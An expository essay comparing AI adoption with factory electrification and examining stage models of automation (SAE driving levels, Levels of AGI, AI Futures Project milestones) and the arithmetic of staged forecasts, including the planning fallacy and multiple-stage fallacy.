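# Gradual and Multi-Path Trajectories of AI Adoption, and the Track Record of Technology Timelines

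## What it means for a technology to follow one path or several

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through an economy, including the changes to work, firms and rules that full use requires. Economic historians have traced it for steam engines, electric motors and computers. The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is still under way. People who agree about what today's AI systems can do often disagree about how many years the rest of the economy will take to adopt AI, and whether adoption will lead to the same outcome in every part of it.

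On the single-endpoint view, all sectors reach the same final state and differ mainly in when they get there. Software firms hand most of their work to machines early, and hospitals and building sites do so later. On the multi-path view, sectors follow different courses and may stay different, so a hospital might settle into an arrangement that no software firm ever passes through. Forecasters often adopt one of these views without noticing. Those who write that AI will reach one level in 2030 and the next in 2035 have assumed that the levels come in a set order, and perhaps also that this order holds in every sector.

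### Capability, product, adoption, diffusion

"AI can do legal research" can mean at least four things. It may mean that researchers have shown in a test that a language model finds the relevant cases, or that a company sells a tool that does this reliably enough for a lawyer to use. It may also mean that law firms have bought the tool, or that they have changed whom they hire, how they bill and what junior lawyers do. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives nearly the same example, which includes a new language model, a research tool built on it, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms.

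Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that. Someone must then build a usable product before adoption, which is the decision of a person or organisation to start using the technology. Full diffusion, with work reorganised around the technology, comes last. These distinctions follow Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The paper argues that speed limits at each stage will spread AI's large economic effects over decades. Some writers treat adoption as part of diffusion, which hides a gap between the two that was very wide for electricity.

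Invention also depends on adoption. In its account of Narayanan and Kapoor, the essay *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers learn from use what they need to fix, so slow adoption can hold back the next round of invention.

### How factories went electric

Electrification is the standard comparison for AI partly because economists had already used it for computers. In *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), David compared the computer to the electric generator to explain why rapid innovation had brought disappointing gains in measured productivity.

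Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned an iron or steel shaft that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which stood in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole network turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use.

Most of the dates come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), which draws on engineering journals of the time. The capability dates from 1873, when a generator first powered an electric motor. The date of the usable product is less clear. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first ran machines on it in 1883, but most motors were too weak for heavy work until Frank Sprague introduced reliable ones of more than one horsepower in 1885. The cheaper, simpler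 alternating-current motor reached the market in 1892. Adoption took another few decades. Electric motors made up about 5 percent of the capacity driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

Most of these early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. Other firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, which engineers called "group drive". General Electric's plant at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting this way. Only "unit drive", with a motor on every machine, got rid of the shafts. Engineers were debating it in the 1890s, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s.

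Factories had good reasons to delay giving each machine its own motor. Under group drive, one motor ran several machines, and it could be fairly small because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Individual motors often required five to seven times as much total capacity. Toolmakers also had to change their machine tools, which they had designed for belts. In 1926, an engineer was still defending group drive for many uses (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

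Yet the money was in the last step. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production cost, so cheaper power on its own changed little. Without shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and extend the building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. (Crocker was collecting reports from people keen on electric drive, so some discount is in order.)

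National figures show the same delay. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, American manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute the delay mainly to existing plants built around shafts, which still worked and were not profitable to scrap. Electricity rates also fell substantially only after 1914–1917. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and labour had become expensive, which gave firms a separate reason to rethink how they used it.

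More recent work makes the lag look less inevitable. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries that used a lot of energy before electrification with industries that used little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already pulling ahead by 1900, and capital and the mix of workers shifted within ten years of electricity's arrival. Comparing industries without regard to location reproduces the familiar long lag. This evidence suggests that much of the national delay was a wait for cheap power, and that factories reorganised quickly once they had it.

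Two other studies have similar findings. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina and finds that those who electrified raised productivity and output relative to those who did not. *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies* (Goldfarb, 2005) examines urban transit, printing and paper making, and attributes the long delays to technical difficulty. Once engineers had a workable solution for an industry, electrification there generally went fast. The half-century from the first motor to the reorganised factory is therefore a fair figure for the United States as a whole, but a poor guide to how long the change took at a particular site, such as a mill next to a dam.

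### The shape of adoption over time

The share of people who use a technology often follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few people adopt it at first, then many do in a short period, and then the curve flattens because most of those who will ever adopt it have done so. The US National Academies' report *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes how forecasters fit such curves to past data to judge when a product is nearing maturity.

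Electric motors in factories fit the pattern well. Their share of capacity rose by about 4 percentage points in the 1890s, then by 20, 28 and 25 points in the next three decades, and by only 8 in the 1930s. But the early part of the curve is easy to misread. An observer in 1900 could have taken electricity for a niche product. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, drawing on David's work, notes that at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and less than 5 percent of factory drive was electric.

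A curve's ceiling is the level at which it flattens, and different uses of one technology can have different ceilings. Electricity took over nearly all the work of turning machines, but when Devine wrote in 1982, most industrial processes that needed heat still got it from burning fuel. That fuel contained roughly fifteen times as much energy as the electricity going into furnaces, electrolysis and similar processes. Devine also cited evidence that electricity was starting to displace fuel for heating too. So a century after Edison began selling power, it was still unclear whether factory heating would follow the same path later or level off at a different ceiling.

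### Two meanings of "gradual"

Writers on AI use "gradual" in two senses, one of which is slow as opposed to sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor use it this way when they ask whether progress will leave people and institutions time to adapt or will come in jumps. *Lab vs. Life* uses it the same way when it contrasts their picture with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation and the world gets a sudden shock.

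At other times "gradual" means step by step, with each step bringing the technology closer to a known end state. One can describe the history of factory power that way, as a progression from one big motor to group drive to unit drive, but not every factory followed that sequence. Some firms went straight from steam to unit drive, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

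It helps to distinguish the speed of a change, or how long it takes, from its shape, or whether sectors share a path and an endpoint. Here, "gradual" refers only to speed. The four futures below are invented, one for each combination of speed and shape.

| | One path | Several paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gradual (decades)** | AI takes over nearly all work in software by 2035, in accounting by 2045, in hospitals by 2060 and on building sites by 2075. | Over forty years software production becomes almost fully automatic. Courts let AI draft rulings but keep human judges. Nursery schools try AI, drop most of it and stay that way. |
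| **Abrupt (a few years)** | AI systems learn to do any desk job and to run capable robots. Within four years almost every sector has automated almost all its work. | Within four years AI takes over translation, software and customer service. Doctors keep the final decision by law, parents insist on human carers, and the division lasts. |

None of the four combinations is contradictory, so the pace of adoption and the number of paths are independent. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly does not show that sectors will end up in different places, and a sudden jump in software would not show that nurseries will be next. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that it is normal, although the impacts might be gradual only at first. Slowness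 alone would not establish Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they have other reasons for it.

The speed of adoption and the number of paths it follows could still be related in practice. If one very general system could suddenly do any job, differences between sectors in law and habit might have little time to matter. Forty years of slow change would give professions, regulators and customers more chance to make adoption differ between sectors. This causal explanation is a guess, though, and needs evidence.

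The apparent speed of adoption also depends on the scale of measurement. If each county or industry changes abruptly but at a different date, the national curve is smooth. The electrification studies suggest that something like this happened, and it could happen with AI.

Separating these ideas leaves two questions about AI. The first is whether it is spreading through the economy along a single path toward a common endpoint, or along several paths that differ by sector in speed and destination. The second is whether staged forecasts, which divide progress into levels and attach a date or a probability to each, predict progress too early, as people commonly say. The questions are connected because a single date for "automation of office work" could be right for software firms and wrong by decades for courts.

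### What a forecast must contain before anyone can score it

In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn said, "I feel perfectly confident that the individual drive will soon be adopted", even for very small machines. Dunn was right about the direction, but the forecast is too vague to tell whether it was too fast. Individual drive became the most common method some fifteen to twenty years later, which may or may not count as "soon", and "adopted" could mean adopted by one workshop or by nearly all of them.

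A scorable forecast needs an event, a date or a probability, and a rule for deciding the outcome. Suppose Dunn had predicted that by 1919 electric motors would supply more than half the capacity driving machinery in American factories. That is a milestone, an event precise enough for people to agree later whether it has happened. The forecast would have been correct, since the share was 53 percent. But the result depends on which motors the rule counts. Only 57 percent of that motor capacity ran on electricity bought from utilities, while the rest ran on power that factories generated themselves. If the rule had counted only motors on purchased power, the share would have been about 30 percent and the forecast would have failed.

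If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening by 1919 and it does not happen, that does not prove the forecaster wrong. Testing such probabilities requires a large batch of 70 percent forecasts, about seven in ten of which should come true. A single best-guess date is cruder, but it is useful for studying speed because its error can be measured in years, early or late.

Much serious forecasting was not designed to test whether predicted dates were right. The National Academies report mentions a 1964 exercise in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked experts to list scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. A breakthrough can be feasible without anyone making it, so its absence in 2014 would not prove the expert wrong. The same report suggests that whether a forecast led to better decisions may be a better measure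 than its accuracy. That standard is reasonable for planners, but it doesn't show whether forecasters expect progress to come too fast.

The decision rule also has to rest on something that somebody will measure. Even if Dunn had named unit drive and a year, the forecast would have been hard to score, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine had to infer the timing from indirect signs such as the engineering debates of the period and the design of machine tools. Forecasts about AI and the reorganisation of work have a similar weakness, because there may be no record of a change in what a firm's junior staff do, even when there is an invoice for the software it bought.

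## Stage models of automation and what they assume

People who forecast automation often take their milestones from an existing list of levels, such as the six levels of driving automation. A stage model needs something that can be at a level (such as a car's software, a job or a firm), a list of levels, a rule for telling which level the thing is at, and a claim that it reaches each level only after the one before. Without the claim about order, the scheme is only a classification. Numbering the blood types from 1 to 4, for example, would not imply that patients progress from one type to the next.

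The best-known scheme, the one for cars, does not meet this strict definition of a stage model, although people regularly use it as one.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts a vehicle's automated features by how they divide the driving between a person and the software. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road, but not choosing the destination.

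| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Handling a failure | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Anywhere |
| 1 | Software does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Software | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person, on request | Set conditions |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Set conditions |
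| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Anywhere a typical driver could drive |

A Level 3 feature might drive the car in slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road, but must take over when the system asks or when something obvious happens, such as a tyre bursting. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the software must handle problems itself. If the motorway ends while the passenger is asleep, for example, it has to bring the car to a safe stop. Level 5 keeps this arrangement but removes the limits on place, weather and time of day, although a Level 5 car may still pull over in a white-out snowstorm that would stop a human driver too.

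The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, and that a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. The levels give engineers and lawyers a workable shared vocabulary, but they are awkward for forecasters, who need milestones that outsiders can check.

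### Assist, reshape, replace

People who write about jobs often use a simpler sequence. *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes three stages. AI first assists by doing repetitive, structured tasks. It then reshapes the job by taking over core tasks, while people move to oversight and interpretation. Finally, it replaces the worker, with no human in the loop. The article calls this a familiar progression across industries. It places radiology well into the reshaping stage, with front-line medical care lagging behind.

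The pace depends on friction, meaning anything other than lack of capability that slows adoption. Examples include regulation, a low tolerance for errors and customers' wish to deal with a person, and the article uses these to explain why airliners still carry two pilots. According to the article, elementary school teaching, investigative journalism and venture capital will probably never reach full replacement. The stages therefore have an order, but a job may never reach the last one. The article does not specify how many core tasks machines must take over before a job counts as reshaped, so two careful observers could place the same law firm at different stages.

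### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with ratings on two axes, performance (how well the system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

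| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow system at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
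| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality has two values, narrow and general. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging and listed no general system at any higher level.

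The ratings cover only capability. A separate scale describes how much independence people give an AI, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but designers and users choose which step to use. Morris and colleagues point out that even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may want an ordinary car for driving lessons, licence tests or pleasure.

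### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, built its milestones to predict a sequence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows the automation of research inside an AI company through three stages.

- The stage of automating coding ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- In the next stage AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the human researchers obsolete.
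- After that, AI improves itself without them. The milestones here include an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. An AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described the Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. This standard is arguably easier to meet than replacing the whole staff, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers and still get a lot of value from the engineers.

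The milestones come in this order because faster coding speeds up the experiments that lead to the next one. The time between them is much less certain. In some of the group's simulations, going from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, one of the forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60 percent chance of doing so within three years.

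### Two routes for firms

The newest scheme, from Castellacci (2026), *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes organisations. It classifies each of a firm's uses of AI partly by whether the firm bought or built the AI, and partly by whether the use is new only to that firm or to its whole market.

Adoption means buying AI for an established use, as when a law firm subscribes to a contract-checking tool. Co-invention means buying it for an unprecedented use, as in Castellacci's hypothetical salmon farm, which uses off-the-shelf image recognition to count sea lice in underwater video. Internalisation means building AI that the firm could have bought, perhaps because its documents must stay on its premises. AI innovation means building AI that is new to the market.

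Castellacci uses these types to derive two trajectories, each with three stages: entry, scaling up and the technology frontier. Both start with a firm that only buys AI. A firm on the co-invention route scales up by finding new uses for the AI it buys, which requires managers who can reorganise work and know their industry well. A firm on the internalisation route scales up by building its own AI, which requires specialist staff and computing infrastructure and so favours large firms. At the frontier, firms on either route build AI that is new to their market. Castellacci calls this account conjectural, a set of expectations for later studies to test. Firms need not go through all three stages. Many may stay at adoption permanently, and most never reach the frontier.

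### Where progress runs along more than one dimension

A forecaster who gives each stage of automation a single date normally has to assume that progress runs along one dimension, that the order of the stages is fixed, that the steps are roughly comparable, and that some system will eventually reach the final stage.

A driverless taxi that works only inside a mapped area, with remote staff on call, is hard to place on a single dimension. Its SAE level depends on what the remote staff do. Suppose the taxi stops in front of an unfamiliar object, and an employee looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the software to drive over it. The software is still driving, so the taxi can be Level 4. If the design sometimes relies on that employee to take over the driving when something fails, the taxi is Level 3. The two taxis would look the same to a pedestrian. The distinction caused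 enough trouble that clearer wording on Levels 3 and 4 and on remote support was among the main changes in the standard's 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

Level 4 also doesn't specify the size of the mapped area or the conditions a system must handle. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower number. SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate axes, the division of work and the operating conditions, into one set of levels for simplicity. As a result, a taxi company that expands from one neighbourhood to forty cities stays at Level 4. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" could refer to a car park or most of a country, depending on the conditions the forecaster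 attaches.

Waymo's driverless taxis are also hard to place in the three-stage sequence for jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East counts them as replacement achieved in a narrow domain, but an employee who identifies bags from a control room looks a lot like a human in the loop.

Systems with uneven abilities are also hard to place on the Levels of AGI. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. A system's overall level depends on how many tasks count as "most", and they did not set a number, though they expected a very high share short of 100 percent. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 88 out of 100 tasks, lands between the 50th and 90th on 5, and falls below the 50th on the other 7 but still matches unskilled people on them. It is an Expert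 if the threshold is 85 tasks, Competent if it is 90, and Emerging if it is 95.

The yes-or-no treatment of generality has also drawn criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees and needs its own levels, and they propose five based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

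Google DeepMind has since proposed a way to measure progress without assigning a single level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the share of a sample of adults that it beats on each. One of the resulting profiles is clearly higher than another only if it is at least as high on every faculty and higher on at least one. If system A beats 95 percent of people at reasoning and 40 percent at social cognition, and system B has those figures the other way round, neither has a clearly higher profile. They could still be ranked by weighting the faculties, but the ranking would depend on the weights, and a hospital and a software firm might choose very different ones.

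### Rungs that stay empty

In 2016 the transport engineer Steven Shladover wrote in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* that Level 4 systems would probably arrive within a decade, while Level 3 systems might never arrive outside slow traffic jams. Level 3 requires the car to regain the attention of a driver who may be daydreaming or asleep, which is so hard that some carmakers had told Shladover they would not attempt it. Level 4 avoids the problem because it never needs the driver. A stage can therefore be skipped because it is worse than the stages before and after it, as group drive was for the factories that went straight from steam to a motor on every machine.

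Firms can skip stages too. Companies founded to develop AI start at Castellacci's frontier, without a period of pure adoption first.

On Castellacci's account, firms can also move back to adoption without changing anything they do. The salmon farm's lice counter is co-invention only as long as no competitor has one. Once others copy it, the same cameras and software count as ordinary adoption. Something similar happens when a supplier starts selling cheaply what a firm had built for itself.

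Some ladders have a guaranteed order because each rung includes the one below. A system that beats 90 percent of skilled adults at a task also beats 50 percent of them, so Expert performance at that task cannot come before Competent performance. An AI that can do all of an AI company's research can also do its coding. But a new model could still jump from Emerging to Expert in a single release, leaving no period in which people could adapt to Competent systems. The guarantee also no longer holds where the AI Futures Project moves from AI research to everything else. An AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work could presumably do AI research, but an AI that does all AI research might still be poor at legal work. The group describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

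### Steps of unequal size

It makes little sense to compare the sizes of the steps between SAE levels, although the evenly spaced numbers make the steps look equal. Going from Level 3 to Level 4 changes who handles failures, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 changes where the car works.

Levels of AGI defines every level above Emerging by percentile, so one can try to measure the steps between those levels. If skill at a task follows a bell curve, Competent (the 50th percentile) is at the mean, Expert (the 90th) is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and Exceptional (the 99th) is 2.33 above it. The steps between these three levels are therefore fairly similar, at 1.28 and 1.05. The step to Superhuman depends on how many people have the skill. The best of a thousand people would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9, which makes the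 last step either 0.9 or 2.5. Real skills may not follow a bell curve, especially at the extremes. The distances also don't measure how long each step takes. Developers could take a month to get from the median to the 90th percentile in one task and ten years in another.

The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence also requires a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful. If the median professional scores 100 and the best human 160, superintelligence begins at 280, because its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Chess ratings could support such a calculation, but legal argument and scientific research have no comparable scale that people agree on.

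### The top rung

Most of these stage models do not assume that automation will reach the highest level. SAE International defines Level 5 without predicting that anyone will build it. The article on jobs exempts several professions from replacement, Castellacci expects most firms to stop short of the frontier, and Morris and colleagues allow that people may build AGI and choose not to let it act alone. Even the AI Futures Project, whose milestones lead most directly to a final state, includes simulations in which progress stalls before reaching it. Determining whether sectors nevertheless share an endpoint requires an argument about technology and economics that is separate from the stage models.

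### Classifying and predicting

A classification can be vague or clumsy, but events can't prove it wrong as they can a prediction. The SAE levels would remain as useful as before if carmakers sold Level 4 features and never bothered with Level 3. The AI Futures Project's model does make predictions, and it would be wrong about one of its main mechanisms if companies automated all their coding and AI research went no faster.

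SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank anything. They imply no order of deployment, and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Few readers notice that clause. The Next Web's *SAE’s vehicle automation classification system is bunk* blames the word "level", which makes people think of video games, where players complete each level to reach the last. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 must have encouraged this. Shladover, who knew the scheme well, called the levels rungs on a ladder in the same article that doubted whether one of them would ever be filled. An essay in Technology and Society argues that a scheme makes a poor roadmap if it points in one direction without indicating whether the destination is desirable.

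The misreading spread further when other fields borrowed the format. The abstract of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023) expresses the hope that the framework will be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are, by providing a common language, which is the aim of a classification scheme. But the title already refers to a path, and by 2026 Burnell and colleagues, who include several of the original authors, were describing the levels as "a series of important stages on the path toward general intelligence". This wording is more defensible for AGI than it would be for cars, because a system that improves at a task does have to pass the lower thresholds. It still adds an order to a scheme modelled on the driving levels, whose publisher disclaims any order.

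To make predictions from a classification, a forecaster needs an account of what moves something from one level to the next, and how fast. The AI Futures Project offers such an account for AI companies, and Castellacci sketches one for other firms by listing the staff, infrastructure and knowledge that each step requires. The SAE levels don't include one, so anyone who writes that Level 5 will follow Level 4 by some date needs another source for both the order and the date.

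## How staged forecasts produce dates, and how the arithmetic goes wrong

A forecaster can turn a list of stages into a date by estimating how long each stage will take and adding the durations. Another method is to estimate the chance that each step succeeds by some year and multiply the chances. A forecaster with good data can also skip the stages and extend a measured trend until it reaches the milestone. People make characteristic mistakes with each method, some of which make the milestone look too close and others too far away.

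### Adding up the stages

Suppose four stages remain before a milestone, and a forecaster's median estimate for each is two years, so each stage is as likely to take more than two years as less. A stage can't take less than zero time but can overrun badly, so forecasters often give durations a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail. Under this distribution, a stage is as likely to take more than twice its median as less than half of it. The width of the distribution depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration. With a sigma of 0.8, each two-year stage has a one in ten chance of finishing within about 0.7 years and a one in ten chance of taking more than 5.6 years.

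The four medians add up to 8 years, but if the stages vary independently, the median of the total is about 10. This is because a stage can finish at most two years early but can run five or ten years late. Each stage takes 2.75 years on average, so the average total is 11. A forecaster who promises the milestone in 8 years has only about a one in three chance of being on time.

If the stages all run fast or all run slow together, perhaps because they depend on the same funding, the median total falls back to 8 years. But there is a one in ten chance of taking more than 22 years, compared with about 18 when the stages are independent.

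The effect appears in real forecasts such as *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*. The report divides the route from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into three stages, with medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. These add up to about nine months, but the report's median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the superhuman coder. The longer figure comes from simulating the whole sequence, which is the right method.

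Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, did something similar for the period before the superhuman coder. They started from an AI that does about as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and listed seven gaps between that and the real job, such as handling very large codebases and working without ready-made tests. Each milestone was strictly harder than the one before, so no gap could be negative. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate, but they are very uncertain. Making the AI fast and cheap enough has a median of 6.9 months and an 80 percent chance of taking between 1 and 48 months. A lognormal curve with that range has an average of about 22 months. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore drew random, positively correlated durations for all the gaps and added those instead of the medians.

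Forecasters at the company FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, but their own medians for the same seven gaps add up to about 75 months.

The list of stages may also be incomplete. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at guessing what skills a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real job, although people did once think chess would require general intelligence. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch do allow time for forgotten gaps, with medians of 5.5, 3 and 14.7 months respectively.

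### The planning fallacy

So far the two-year medians have been correct. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent finished by their best-guess date. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those guesses averaged 48.6 days, and slightly fewer than half the students met them.

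In a later experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74 percent of their thoughts concerned the future, nearly all of them plans for finishing the work, and 7 percent concerned past experience. Asking another group only to recall how past assignments had gone did not remove the optimistic bias. It disappeared when students also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen. Sixty percent of these students finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of those who got no prompt. But the average size of the error hardly changed (1.9 days against 1.8), because some predictions were now too early and others too late.

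*Backward planning* cites studies that found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the usual remedy, reference-class forecasting, in which forecasters collect similar finished projects and start from how long those took. This works for bridges and theses, but it is harder for a superhuman coder because nobody has built one and any choice of similar projects is debatable.

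The planning fallacy also doesn't apply to everyone. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked other people to predict when the students would finish, and these observers predicted dates that were too late. So the research is a good reason to distrust a company's launch date for its own product, but a much weaker reason to think an outside forecaster will be too optimistic about the same launch.

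### Multiplying the steps

If four steps must all succeed by 2035, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. The outcome is less likely than not, which is easy to miss when each step is likely. Each step would need a chance of about 84 percent to give the outcome even odds.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would be running at scale by 2043. They gave a 60 percent chance to the necessary algorithms, 40 percent to a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16 percent to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, 60 percent to cheap and capable robots, and 46 percent to a massive expansion of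 chip and power production. The other five probabilities were the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70 percent), deliberate delay on AI's own advice (90), war (70), pandemics (90) and depression (95). The product is 0.4 percent.

Multiplying ten probabilities turns small, consistent disagreements about each step into a large disagreement about the result. Someone who thinks each step is half as likely to fail would give the first step 80 percent instead of 60, the second 70 instead of 40, and so on. Their result would be 12 percent, thirty times the original estimate.

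### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50 percent chance of passing each one, for a combined chance of 1.6 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the last two, but prediction markets implied a chance of about 75 percent.

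Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to name the general error of listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, concedes that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. The mistake was thinking that a candidate who had already won four times would still face even odds.

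The probability for each step has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and those successes are evidence about how hard the remaining steps are. Suppose again that each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance, but that the underlying problem is either easy (a 75 percent chance) or hard. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success if the problem is easy and a 35 percent chance if it is hard, which still averages to 80 percent. But the chance that all four succeed is 61 percent instead of 41, because three successes would almost rule out the hard case and raise the chance of the fourth to 94 percent. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

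Forecasters also leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. If a second, independent route also has a 41 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent. If the two routes share their first two steps and then separate, that chance falls to 56 percent. Trump never had to win Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had gathered enough delegates in the fifth.

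Finally, people avoid probabilities that sound overconfident. A forecaster who splits an 80 percent step into two equally likely parts should give each part about 89 percent. A cautious forecaster who gives each part 80 percent again has cut the overall chance to 64 percent just by describing the step in more detail, and a sceptic can lower it further by splitting the step into more parts.

Several people who discussed Yudkowsky's essay disliked the label. It lets readers dismiss any forecast with stages, they argued, without finding a number in it that is wrong. One of them had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and remembered its best forecasters using this method all the time. Yudkowsky advises against ever using it, which seems too strong. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer, and the main evidence that people can't supply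 them is one forecast that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong. (A participant's memory of a tournament isn't strong evidence either.)

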